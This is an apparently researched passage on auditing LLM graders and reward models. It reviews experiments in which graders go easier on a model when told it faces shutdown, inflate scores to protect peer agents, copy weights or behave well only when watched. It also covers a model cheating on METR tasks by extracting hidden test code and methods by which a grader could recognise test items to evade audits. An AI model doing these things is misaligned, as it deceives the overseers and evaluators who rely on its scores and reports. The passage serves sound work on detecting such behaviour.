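The three graders made 18,240 judgments across the four prompts. The most striking result came from DeepSeek-R1, which called 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe with the neutral prompt but only 23.3% with the deployment note, a drop of 9.8 percentage points. In the detailed results for HarmBench and WildGuard, every grader was more lenient on average with every note, by 0.3 to 2.6 points. The paper's summary gives larger averages of 2.2 to 3.5 points. Some of this leniency corrected mistakes. For example, Qwen called 10% of the safe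 HarmBench responses unsafe with the neutral prompt and 7.3% with each of the notes.

### Why 72 cells are not 72 trials

Gupta and colleagues tested for a general tendency by dividing the HarmBench and WildGuard results into 72 cells, one for each combination of grader, benchmark, kind of response and note. They report that 58 cells shifted toward leniency or did not shift. If each cell were a fair coin flip, the probability of a count at least that high would be below 0.001.

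This test treats a cell with no change as lenient. The detailed results in the same paper also give slightly different totals, with 56 such cells instead of 58:

| Benchmark | More lenient | No change | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |

Without the ten unchanged cells, 46 of 62 are lenient. If the cells were independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least that many lenient cells would still be only about 0.0001. But nearly all of the imbalance comes from HarmBench. On WildGuard, the split is 16 to 13, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36), and ten of the 16 lenient cells belong to one grader, DeepSeek-V3.

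The cells are not independent, because the three notes share a baseline. DeepSeek-V3 called one of the 150 HarmBench refusals unsafe with the neutral prompt and none with any of the notes, so a single verdict produced three lenient cells. More generally, if the notes have no effect, the four runs are interchangeable. Ignoring ties, the neutral run then has the highest unsafe rate with probability 1/4, which makes all three cells lenient. If the cells were independent, all three would be lenient with probability only 1/8.

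A fairer count treats each combination of grader, benchmark and kind of response as one observation. There are 24 combinations, two of which had an unsafe rate of zero in every run. In the other 22, the neutral run had the highest rate 11 times, compared with 5.5 expected by chance. The probability of 11 or more by chance is about 1%. Three of the 11 are sets of refusals in which the neutral run had only one or two unsafe verdicts. Without any of the refusals, the count is 8 of 18, and the probability of 8 or more by chance is about 6%. The evidence for general leniency is therefore much weaker than the original test suggested.

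McNemar tests on individual responses avoid the problem of counting cells. Gupta and colleagues report these tests for the five cells they describe as having the largest shifts, all toward leniency. They leave out an 11.3-point shift toward strictness in DeepSeek-V3's verdicts on MT-Bench refusals. They also mention no correction for selecting cells by the size of the shift. A Bonferroni correction for 72 cells would require p < 0.0007, but they report most of the results only as p < 0.01 or p < 0.05.

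One of the reported p-values also looks too small. For DeepSeek-V3 on flawed MT-Bench answers, the paper gives p < 0.001, but the number of unsafe verdicts fell by only 10 out of 80. Even if only ten verdicts changed, all in the same direction, an exact two-sided test would give p = 0.002.

The best-supported finding is limited to subtly harmful HarmBench responses, on which all three graders became more lenient with all three notes, by 2.3 to 9.8 points. On subtly harmful WildGuard responses, the shifts ranged from −6.5 to +2.4 points.

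### The missing repeat

As in a swap test, the tester needs to repeat the unchanged prompt for comparison. Gupta and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with a setting that makes its output partly random, but they don't report a second run of the neutral prompt. Suppose 30 of 150 verdicts differ between two runs of the same prompt. The difference in the number of unsafe verdicts then has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5 verdicts (3.7 percentage points). A shift of −9.8 points would be larger than this random variation usually produces, but DeepSeek-R1's shift of −2.3 points with the shutdown note would not.

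*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) made this comparison for a grader that chooses between two answers. One set of instructions asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. It changed outcomes 28.2 percentage points more often than unchanged reruns did and lowered the overall score by 4.09 points. Instructions that put accuracy first changed outcomes 6.7 percentage points more often than unchanged reruns did but barely moved the overall score, so a tester who looked only at that score would have missed the effect.

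Ordinary changes to a prompt can shift leniency more than the notes about consequences did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models judge whether 600 answers were accurate. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Nothing was at stake for any model in these prompts. To isolate the effect of stakes, a tester would need a control note of similar length that also mentions a safety evaluation but no consequences.

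### Reasoning that does not mention the note

Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences and found none. They report 4,560 judgments, but their detailed results for this grader cover only 3,460. They conclude that reading a grader's reasoning cannot reveal this bias.

The search looked for fixed words and phrases, including "consequence", "permanently" and "production". Some of these should turn up by chance when a grader reasons about harmful requests, such as those about drug production. The search found none in thousands of texts, so it may not have been reading the reasoning properly. Planting a few known examples among the texts would have checked this. A keyword search can also miss paraphrases, and as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, a grader may process the note without mentioning it.

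Other experiments suggest that graders often, but not always, fail to mention the cues that influence their choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of answers and asked six older graders to choose one and give a short reason. The labels dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. When the researchers swapped the labels on explanations of factual questions, GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer changed by 30 percentage points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B had similar shifts of 37 and 32 points, but mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their reasons. On creative writing, these two graders mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of their reasons.

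If a grader reads about shutdown and doesn't mention it, that is poor evidence of concealment, because graders are often just as silent about labels with no consequences, such as dates, which they have no motive to hide. A mention of the cue is a useful warning, but the cue may still have affected a grader that doesn't mention it.

### Graders that decide another model's fate

In more elaborate experiments, the grader is a tool-using agent that learns while working that a low score will lead to another AI agent being shut down. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflating scores, sabotaging shutdown mechanisms and copying model weights as ways one model may protect another.

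*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated such experiments with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one task, the grader grades another agent's financial management from A to C. The accounts show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, which triggers that agent's shutdown. In another task, the grader scores 20 outputs that the experimenters designed to fail. A file or memory entry describes how well the grader and the other agent have worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

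The graders favoured the other agent in their evaluations, and for most tasks they did so more when the trust score was high. The direction of the effect matched the original experiments better than its size did. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with their unchanged setup, their results also differed from their first ones, perhaps because the provider had changed the model.

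The replication then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rate of misbehaviour did not differ significantly between the two cases, which is evidence against a special loyalty to other AI systems. However, with 50 runs in each condition and rates near one half, the standard error of a difference is 10 percentage points, so a single comparison could easily miss a difference of 15 points. The experiments also don't establish the cause, which may be that graders are reluctant to harm anyone or that they treat a good working relationship as a sign of good work.

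For bias testing, where the effect appears matters more than what causes it. If a developer tests a grader on anonymous answers and then uses it to decide which agents to keep, the grader may be more or less lenient than it was in the test. The test should give the grader the same information about the graded system and its future that it will have in actual use.

### How training finds a reward model's errors

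Even if a grader behaves the same way in a test and in use, the answers it scores can change. Training is designed to change them by reinforcing answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a reward equals an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For an answer chosen at random, the average error is zero. If a developer generates 16 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest reward, that reward is on average 2.5 above the mean, with quality and error each contributing 1.25. With 1,000 answers, the error in the chosen answer's reward averages 2.3. A comparison with human labels on random answers would show no bias, even though the reward model overrates the answers that the developer uses.

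Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original system. According to a standard result that *Reward Bias Substitution* uses, the best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the answer becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, relative to the others, as it would be with the correct reward.

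The formula also shows that training depends on more than how a reward model ranks answers. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that agree on every comparison can produce different systems. A test that counts only which of two answers wins would give both reward models the same score.

An optimiser can also find errors in the scoring program. Wahi had a language model repeatedly rewrite a grader's instructions to bring its scores closer to reference scores for the same code. One rewrite deleted the whole rubric, which led to the unreadable output and automatic 3s mentioned in the first section. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the grader's usual mix of 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program kept the empty instructions as an improvement.

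### When one bias replaces another

The usual response to a biased reward model is to remove the bias and test again. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows how the model can pass the second test even though training with the corrected rewards makes the system worse in another way.

Its authors trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

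corrected reward = reward − λ × tokens/100

With λ at 4, the penalty for another 50 tokens was two points. The researchers ran the training four times each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy were the same as before training, so the penalty caused the overconfidence and the drop in accuracy.

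*Reward Bias Substitution* attributes this result to the reward model partly rewarding both length and confidence. Once length no longer raises the reward, training pushes harder on confidence. This fits the earlier finding that reward models give hesitant answers lower scores. A short answer also has less room for a caveat, so the length penalty may have encouraged confidence directly. In either case, a tester who measured only length would report success.

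Some tests must pass because of how the correction works. Suppose a regression on a set of test answers shows that each additional 100 words adds 0.5 to the reward, with other features held constant, and the developer subtracts 0.5 for every 100 words. Repeating the regression on the same answers will then, as a matter of arithmetic, give a coefficient of exactly zero for length and leave the other coefficients unchanged. But the trained system will write different answers, and on those the corrected reward may depend on length again, or more strongly on something else.

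*Reward Bias Substitution* distinguishes successful correction from two failures. In bias substitution, another unwanted feature changes and true quality does not improve. In overcorrection, no other unwanted feature changes but true quality falls. The paper proves that all three outcomes can give identical results on a fixed set of test answers, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because the outcome depends on what the system writes after training. More data from the same set cannot help. Neither can a sequential test, which would still limit false alarms but would not test the answers the system writes after training.

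The remedy is to examine answers selected by the corrected reward model or written by a system trained with it. The paper recommends doing this with at least two starting systems and measuring changes in length, confidence and agreement with users, as well as correctness. It found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. The corrections may have worked, but if they failed, the published tests could not have shown it.

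A similar pattern appears in *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, which tested the small open model OLMo-3-7B after each of three stages of training. The combined rate of four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. But copying another model's weights fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, while behaving well only when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A test for copying alone would have suggested a large improvement. These figures come from one model, and its training was not intended to remove any of the four behaviours.

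### Successes that depend on the definition

Scores may also stop measuring what the tester thinks they measure. The clearest recent example is the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

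GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

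| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows why the range is so wide. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves two honestly, fails four and cheats on four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the attempts with cheating are excluded, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above one half. Because few tasks are very long, a handful of such attempts can change the estimated horizon greatly.

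Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated removes information unevenly. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. If a model tends to cheat when it can't solve a task, discarding those attempts also leaves an easier set, which overstates the model's ability. Counting them as failures can understate it, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

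METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

No test on a sequence of passes can detect this problem, because a pass obtained by cheating looks the same as any other. Wahi's agents, which copied stored answer keys, passed 100% of the time, though their true pass rate was 68%. Wahi's remedy is to add canary cases that no honest agent can pass. Passing one is strong evidence of cheating, whatever the rest of the record looks like. The canaries catch only agents that take the shortcut they contain.

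### How well models recognise evaluations

Cheating and strategic good behaviour are both easier for a model that can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model read each record and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether its purpose was to get a useful result or to measure performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

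The researchers report the probability that a random evaluation scores higher than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, a model at about 0.88 could flag 80% of evaluations along with 20% of real use, so a figure of 0.89 does not mean that a model is right 89% of the time. If one interaction in 1,000 is an evaluation, only 0.4% of flagged interactions would be evaluations. A model that behaved differently whenever it suspected a test would therefore often do so in ordinary use too, where developers could observe it.

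The measurement also depends on which questions are asked. On two benchmarks of practical tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never gave the answer indicating an evaluation when asked about the motive for the interaction, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin. Using the same questions for every model lowered some results by up to 0.08. The real-use records are another problem, because every model rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. Which model produced a record explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none.

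Most importantly, Li and colleagues asked the models directly. They treat the results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The results measure an ability, not how often a model thinks about evaluation during its own work.

Earlier figures measured how often models mentioned being evaluated. Apollo Research reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning did this in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of other goals. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described such remarks rising from 20% to 80% during training. These rates depend on the test material and on how much of its reasoning a model writes down, so they are not comparable with the results of *EvalDetectBench*. They are also lower limits on how often models recognise tests, since a model that recognises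 one may not mention it.

Developers can reduce the problem by testing with real conversations. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used automatic labels to estimate how often the new model would break the rules. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the estimates with GPT-5.5's actual record. The median error was a factor of 1.2.

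That check doesn't cover the whole problem, because GPT-5.5 was continuing its own conversations while GPT-5.6 Sol was continuing another model's. Li and colleagues found that signs of the original model's family remained even after as many as nine messages at the end of a conversation were rewritten. OpenAI's error figure also doesn't measure bias in the automatic labels if that bias was the same for simulated and real replies.

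### Sensitivity and strategy

A grader that becomes lenient after reading a note about shutdown may be trying to protect the other model, or the note may simply change its output, as a reworded rubric would. Most of these experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations.

High scores helped the evaluated model in all three notes, so a grader that favoured the model would be lenient each time, and so would one that reacted to any mention of an important evaluation. Either tendency could explain the leniency after the deployment note, which Gupta and colleagues call a paradox. They had expected that note to make graders stricter because it promises a reward for high scores instead of a penalty for low ones. A fourth note could help separate the two explanations by saying that models with high scores would be shut down. A grader that favours the model should then become stricter, while one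 that reacts to any mention of an important evaluation should stay lenient.

Another way is to vary whether the grader believes anyone is watching. One task in *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* does this by telling the grader in one condition that it faces retraining or replacement if it disobeys. If the grader behaves well only in that condition, this is better evidence of strategy than a shift in average scores, although the two prompts also differ in wording. The replication also used a language model to classify Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. In 99% of the transcripts with misbehaviour, Kimi K2.5 acknowledged that its action conflicted with its instructions and gave a reason for the action. This is evidence of deliberate disobedience in that setting, but the stated reason may not be the real cause.

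Researchers can also directly change the internal activity of open models. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or removing activity associated with awareness of evaluation changed how safely a model behaved. These experiments show that the activity influences behaviour, but not that the model is pursuing a goal.

This difference affects how a developer should fix the problem. If a grader merely reacts to a sentence about consequences, removing that sentence from its prompt should be enough. A strategic grader could respond to anything else that distinguishes a test from ordinary use, including an anchor item it has seen many times, so the developer would have to make the test items indistinguishable from the answers the grader normally scores.

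## What can be proved when the tester or the grader adapts

A tester who finds that a grader misjudges chemistry answers will want to check more chemistry answers. Betting tests permit this, because the tester may use everything seen so far to choose the next case. A grader that adapts is harder to handle. The limit on false alarms still holds, but the test can't detect a bias that the grader doesn't show on test items. Several theorems show how a grader with advance access to the test could pass it without any information about the answers.

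### Searching for a weak spot

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) ask what an auditor can conclude from a few dozen cases chosen one by one while looking for failures. These cases can't show average performance, because the auditor picked hard ones on purpose. Zhou and colleagues therefore test two other claims. Let q be the lowest acceptable average score and ε the smallest share of all cases that counts as a subgroup.

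- The model's null is that every subgroup of at least that size has an average score of q or more.
- The auditor's null is that, after at most m cases, the auditor's search will select only subgroups with an average below q.

Rejecting the model's null means the system has a failure mode, which is a subgroup whose average score is below q. Rejecting the auditor's null means the system passed this particular audit. When the system is a grader, the score can be 1 if its verdict matches a human label and 0 if not. A failure mode is then a kind of answer that the grader often misjudges.

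Suppose q is 85% and the auditor suspects that accuracy is only 60% in some subgroup. Each time, she names a subgroup and then draws a case from it at random. A correct verdict multiplies her wealth by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71, and a wrong one by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67. If the subgroup's accuracy is 85% or more, her wealth does not grow on average, however she chose the subgroup. With α set at 5%, she reports a failure mode when her wealth reaches 20 units. This takes about 16 cases in a subgroup with 60% accuracy.

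The random draw within the subgroup is essential because an auditor who hand-picks answers that she expects the grader to misjudge can accumulate wealth against a good grader too. Similarly, if she writes the cases herself or has a language model generate them, the failing subgroup may be rarer in real use than ε, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

The auditor's null hypothesis is that the search settles on a failure mode at case m. Before case m, such a search can produce the same records as one that never finds a failure mode, so no test with a false-alarm rate of α has power above α. After case m, the auditor bets on good scores, and high wealth is evidence against the null because the scores are too good for a search that has settled on a failure mode.

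At most one of the two nulls can be true, since no search can settle on a failing subgroup if none exists. The auditor can therefore run both tests with a threshold of 1/α without a Bonferroni correction. But both nulls are false if a failure mode exists and the search misses it, in which case the system correctly passes the audit even though it is unreliable. A pass shows only that at least one subgroup selected from case m onwards met the threshold.

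The two nulls become exact opposites if m grows without limit and the search is asymptotically consistent, meaning that it ends up in failing subgroups whenever any exist. Sampling at random and fitting a model that predicts the scores can satisfy this condition. The guarantee applies to an endless search, so we can conclude little from it about an audit of 250 cases.

### How the audits performed

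In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated right and wrong answers to 448 science questions, with an accuracy threshold of 85%. In three conditions of differing severity, chemistry was the weak subject, with accuracies between 25% and 77%. In a fourth, no subject fell below the threshold. They set α to 5% and m to 40, allowed at most 250 cases per audit, and repeated every audit 100 times.

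An auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases. The adaptive auditor had to find it, so it retrained small neural networks after every case to predict where the next errors would be. Its most powerful betting method estimated the failure rate as it went and held back some money in case the search found the failure mode late. Auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance had much less power, and often declared a pass even though chemistry was failing.

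In the condition with no failure mode, no method reported one. With no false alarms in a hundred audits, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is within the 5% limit. The adaptive auditor needed many more cases than the others to declare a pass, because its search kept finding the weakest subgroups.

A second experiment used real errors from a language model that had extracted 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the less accurate categories more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84), and the same betting method again did best.

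These methods assume that the score depends only on the case, apart from independent random variation. If a grader changes in response to the audit, a subgroup no longer has one average score for the auditor to test.

### A grader that recognises test items

Suppose a grader picks the first slot 70% of the time in ordinary use, but chooses fairly on test items that it recognises. If it recognises a share ρ of them, its first-slot rate during the test is

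p = 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − ρ)

A gambler who knows p does best by staking 2p − 1 of her wealth. The logarithm of her wealth then grows on average by

g = p × ln(2p) + (1 − p) × ln(2(1 − p))

per item, so she needs roughly ln(20)/g items to reach 20 units:

| Share of test items recognised | First-slot rate in the test | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 36 |
| Half | 60% | 149 |
| Four in five | 54% | 935 |
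| Nine in ten | 52% | 3,700 |
| All | 50% | No detection |

The number of items is close to 37/(1 − ρ)², so halving the share that the grader fails to recognise quadruples it. The four-in-five row is realistic for models at the upper end of *EvalDetectBench*, although those models were asked directly whether a record came from an evaluation.

These figures are optimistic because they assume the gambler knows p. If she instead estimates it from earlier verdicts, she needs about 60 items when the grader recognises none, 280 when it recognises half and 9,200 when it recognises nine in ten. With a fixed stake of 40%, she loses money once the grader recognises half the items.

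When the grader recognises every item, every bet the tester makes is fair. Her test is still valid, since it would rarely flag an unbiased grader as biased. But a biased grader produces the same records as an unbiased one, so passing the test is no evidence either way.

The gambler needs fewer items if she knows which ones the grader is likely to recognise. If half are familiar and she bets only on the others, she needs about 73 items in total instead of 149.

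Fixed anchor items are especially vulnerable because the grader scores them repeatedly. With Li's anchor method and 2,000 live answers a day, it scores each of the 200 anchors about twice a day. A grader with no memory between calls can't detect the repetition, but it might still memorise the anchors if its developer fine-tunes it on its own logs, or if the anchors come from a public dataset that a later version is trained on, human labels included. The grader could then score the anchors as before while its scoring of live answers drifts, even if it has no strategy. A fall in the live scores would look like a fault in the graded system. Fresh anchors prevent this but require new human labels.

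### Passing a test without knowledge

Some graders report a probability that an answer is good, and people's labels later show whether it was. A natural check is whether the average probability matches the share of good answers. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how a forecaster can pass this check without any knowledge. In terms of a grader, the method keeps a running total of reported probabilities minus labels, with 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one:

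- if the total is zero, report 50%
- if it is negative, report 100%
- if it is positive, report 0%

From the first answer on, the total is always +0.5 or −0.5. After 100 answers, the average probability is therefore within half a percentage point of the share of good answers, even though the grader hasn't read any of the answers.

A calibration test is stricter. It requires that about 70% of the answers given a probability near 70% turn out to be good, and likewise for every other probability. The running-total method fails this test if 90% of the answers are good, because 90% of those it rates at 0% are good. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who may randomise can still pass a calibration test in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. Every method that doesn't randomise fails on some sequence. For example, an opponent can make the outcome good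 whenever the forecast is below 50% and bad otherwise.

The problem extends far beyond calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers any test that takes the forecasts and outcomes and returns a verdict, provided it rarely rejects a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. A forecaster without knowledge can pass every such test on any sequence. The proof treats testing as a game against nature:

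1. If nature first chose the probabilities and revealed them, the forecaster could report them and would pass with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the test's permitted rate of rejecting true forecasts.
2. Under the conditions of the minimax theorem, the order of moves in such a game doesn't matter, as long as the players may randomise.
3. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that passes with probability about 1 − ε, whatever nature does.

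Olszewski and Sandroni extend this result to tests with no fixed end whose verdict at any time depends only on the outcomes and forecasts up to then, so a larger dataset doesn't help.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, give an especially simple strategy against betting tests. Before each forecast, the gambler announces a stake S(p) for every probability p that the forecaster might report. If y is the outcome, her wealth then changes by

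S(p) × (y − p)

Suppose the tester's stake is S(p) = 0.6 − p, so she bets on a good answer if the grader reports a probability p below 60% and on a bad one if it reports more. If the grader reports 60%, the stake is zero and her wealth stays the same. If S(p) is positive for every p, the grader reports 100%, and if it is negative for every p, the grader reports 0%. She can't win in either case. One of these three kinds of report is always available when S is continuous, so her wealth never grows. If S jumps at some probability, such as 50%, the grader may also need to randomize its reports slightly. *Predictions as statements and decisions* extends the result to outcomes with more than two values.

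The forecasts still have value. A grader that uses Foster and Vohra's method is calibrated, and the survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) presents the approach as a way to derive good forecasts from a clearly stated evaluation. But calibration does not imply that the grader can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### When the theorems apply to a grader

All these strategies use past outcomes, so the grader must receive the labels for earlier answers. A frozen grader that receives one answer per prompt and no labels can't carry them out. A developer who recalibrates a grader after every batch of labels supplies the necessary information. The grader must also be given the details of the test, or be adjusted by someone who knows them, and must be able to report any probability.

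The two-slot test doesn't meet that last condition, since coin flips fix the probability at one half. Information about the gambler's bets can still help a grader that keeps track of its verdicts. Suppose she always bets on the slot that is ahead, as she does when she estimates the rate from earlier verdicts. A grader that ignores quality and always picks the slot that is behind would leave her with 0.12 units after 100 comparisons. Betting on whether each verdict repeats the last would expose this grader quickly, unless its strategy also accounted for that bet.

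### Tests that require knowledge

A test can catch an uninformed forecaster if there are limits on what the true probabilities can be. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) first shows how he can pass when there are no such limits. The forecaster announces a probability for every possible record of ten labels, and passes if he gave the actual record a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. He can pick one of the 1,024 records at random, declare it impossible and raise the benchmark's probabilities for all the others by the same factor. He then fails only if the record he picked occurs, and the chance of that is about 0.1%.

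Suppose everyone knows that the labels are independent with a constant rate of good answers, so the forecaster must announce a single rate. Suppose also that the benchmark initially gives every rate equal weight. If 60 of 100 answers are good, any announced rate between 50% and 69% passes. The range narrows to roughly 56–64% if 600 of 1,000 are good. A forecaster who knows the rate will probably pass, but no method of guessing works for every possible rate.

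Pomatto proves that a set of possible probability laws allows such a test exactly when some weighted average of the laws is sufficiently different from each of them. In the example, averaging over all constant rates gives a law under which early labels help to predict later ones, although they don't under any single constant rate. The best test compares the forecaster's predictions with those of such an average. But the tester has to be right about the set of laws. If the quality of the answers drifts, the true law is not in the set, and the test doesn't guarantee that an honest forecaster who reports it will pass.

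A weaker assumption is that the order of the outcomes carries no information. A tester can ensure this by shuffling the items. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) proves that, under this assumption, forecasts made one at a time can be tested in principle, but it gives no probability of exposing an uninformed forecaster. The theorem covers only sequences of outcomes, so applying it to a grader that reads each answer before making a forecast would require further work.

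The tester can also require the forecaster to state in advance what he would predict after every possible sequence of outcomes, as Olszewski and Sandroni do in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). Their test accepts the true probabilities with probability 1, and every random strategy fails it on a topologically large set of sequences. They do not claim that an uninformed forecaster is likely to fail. If the grader is frozen, a tester could approximate these advance predictions by rerunning the grader with invented labels for the earlier answers.

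A better measure of performance is more useful to most developers than these constructions. In *Calibeating* (2023), Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error small. Suppose it rains every second day. Forecasting 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is forecasting 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, but the Brier scores are 0.25 and 0. The running-total method also scores badly. If 90% of answers are good, its Brier score is about 0.18, twice the 0.09 from reporting 90% every time. A grader that can't beat that constant forecast hasn't shown that it can tell good answers from bad ones.

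### Providers that answer auditors differently

Many developers use a grader through a provider's interface and can't see which model is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider might detect benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model, or randomly mix in answers from a cheaper model. A bias test would then describe a grader that handles only part of the developer's work.

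Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a way to check whether a provider is running the same model as an auditor's copy when the model's weights are public. The auditor sends each prompt to the provider once and runs it 100 times on her own copy. She uses her copy to score how unusual each answer's words are, then ranks the provider's answer among her own 100. If the models are the same, every rank is about equally likely, so the ranks from 100 prompts should be spread evenly, whereas a different model's ranks tend to bunch together.

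The prompts come from real conversations and the auditor sends each only once, so they should look like ordinary traffic. A competing test used ten prompts with ten calls each, which is easier to notice.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers the provider replaced from none to all, and averaged the check's power over those shares. The check detected large changes more reliably than subtle ones. Its average power was 0.86 to 0.90 when the substitute had a hidden prompt telling it to ignore its safety rules, and 0.39 to 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits per weight to save money. For two of the three models compressed to 8 bits, it was about 0.05, no better than the permitted false-alarm rate.

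The rank test may also raise too many false alarms. When the same Llama model ran on a different graphics processor, the test reported a difference in 9.4% of trials instead of 5%. But it was less sensitive than the competing test to a trivial change. One provider left out the space at the start of each Mistral answer, and the competing test, which compares characters, reported a difference every time. After the researchers restored the space, its rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

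Zhu and colleagues haven't tried the method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could reroute the prompts most likely to produce unusual ranks. Secure hardware that proves which program is running would avoid this problem, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* notes that providers would have to adopt it.

### Hiding the test

An unannounced test restores the assumption that the grader's behaviour doesn't depend on the testing rule. The theorems on strategic forecasters assume instead that the forecaster sees the rule before choosing a strategy. The rule must therefore stay secret, not just the date of the test. Drawing the test secretly from a known list isn't enough if the forecaster also knows the odds of each test being drawn. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that he can still make rejection unlikely on every sequence of outcomes when every test on the list uses only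 the forecasts and outcomes so far. However, no single strategy passes every test of this kind, so a rule he can't anticipate may still expose him.

If test items are sampled from ordinary traffic, the developer can again assume that the grader treats them like the rest of its work. The surest method is to choose the items after the grader has given its verdicts. A developer can send people a random sample of the answers graded yesterday to label, and nothing could have marked those answers as a test when the grader scored them. The two-slot test needs no special items. If a coin decides the order in every live comparison and the developer saves the result, each comparison is a test item, and ρ in the earlier calculation is zero. Tests that use edited answers can't be run this way, because those answers have to enter the traffic as extra items and may look unusual.

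Testing at random times restores the assumption that the tested moments represent all the others. Suppose a provider substitutes a cheaper, biased grader for one hour in ten. Thirty tests at the same hour each day may miss it every time, while thirty at random times have a 96% chance of reaching it at least once. Detecting its bias takes many more tests. If the substitute picks the first slot 70% of the time and the usual grader is fair, the overall rate at random times is 52%, and the gambler again needs about 3,700 comparisons.
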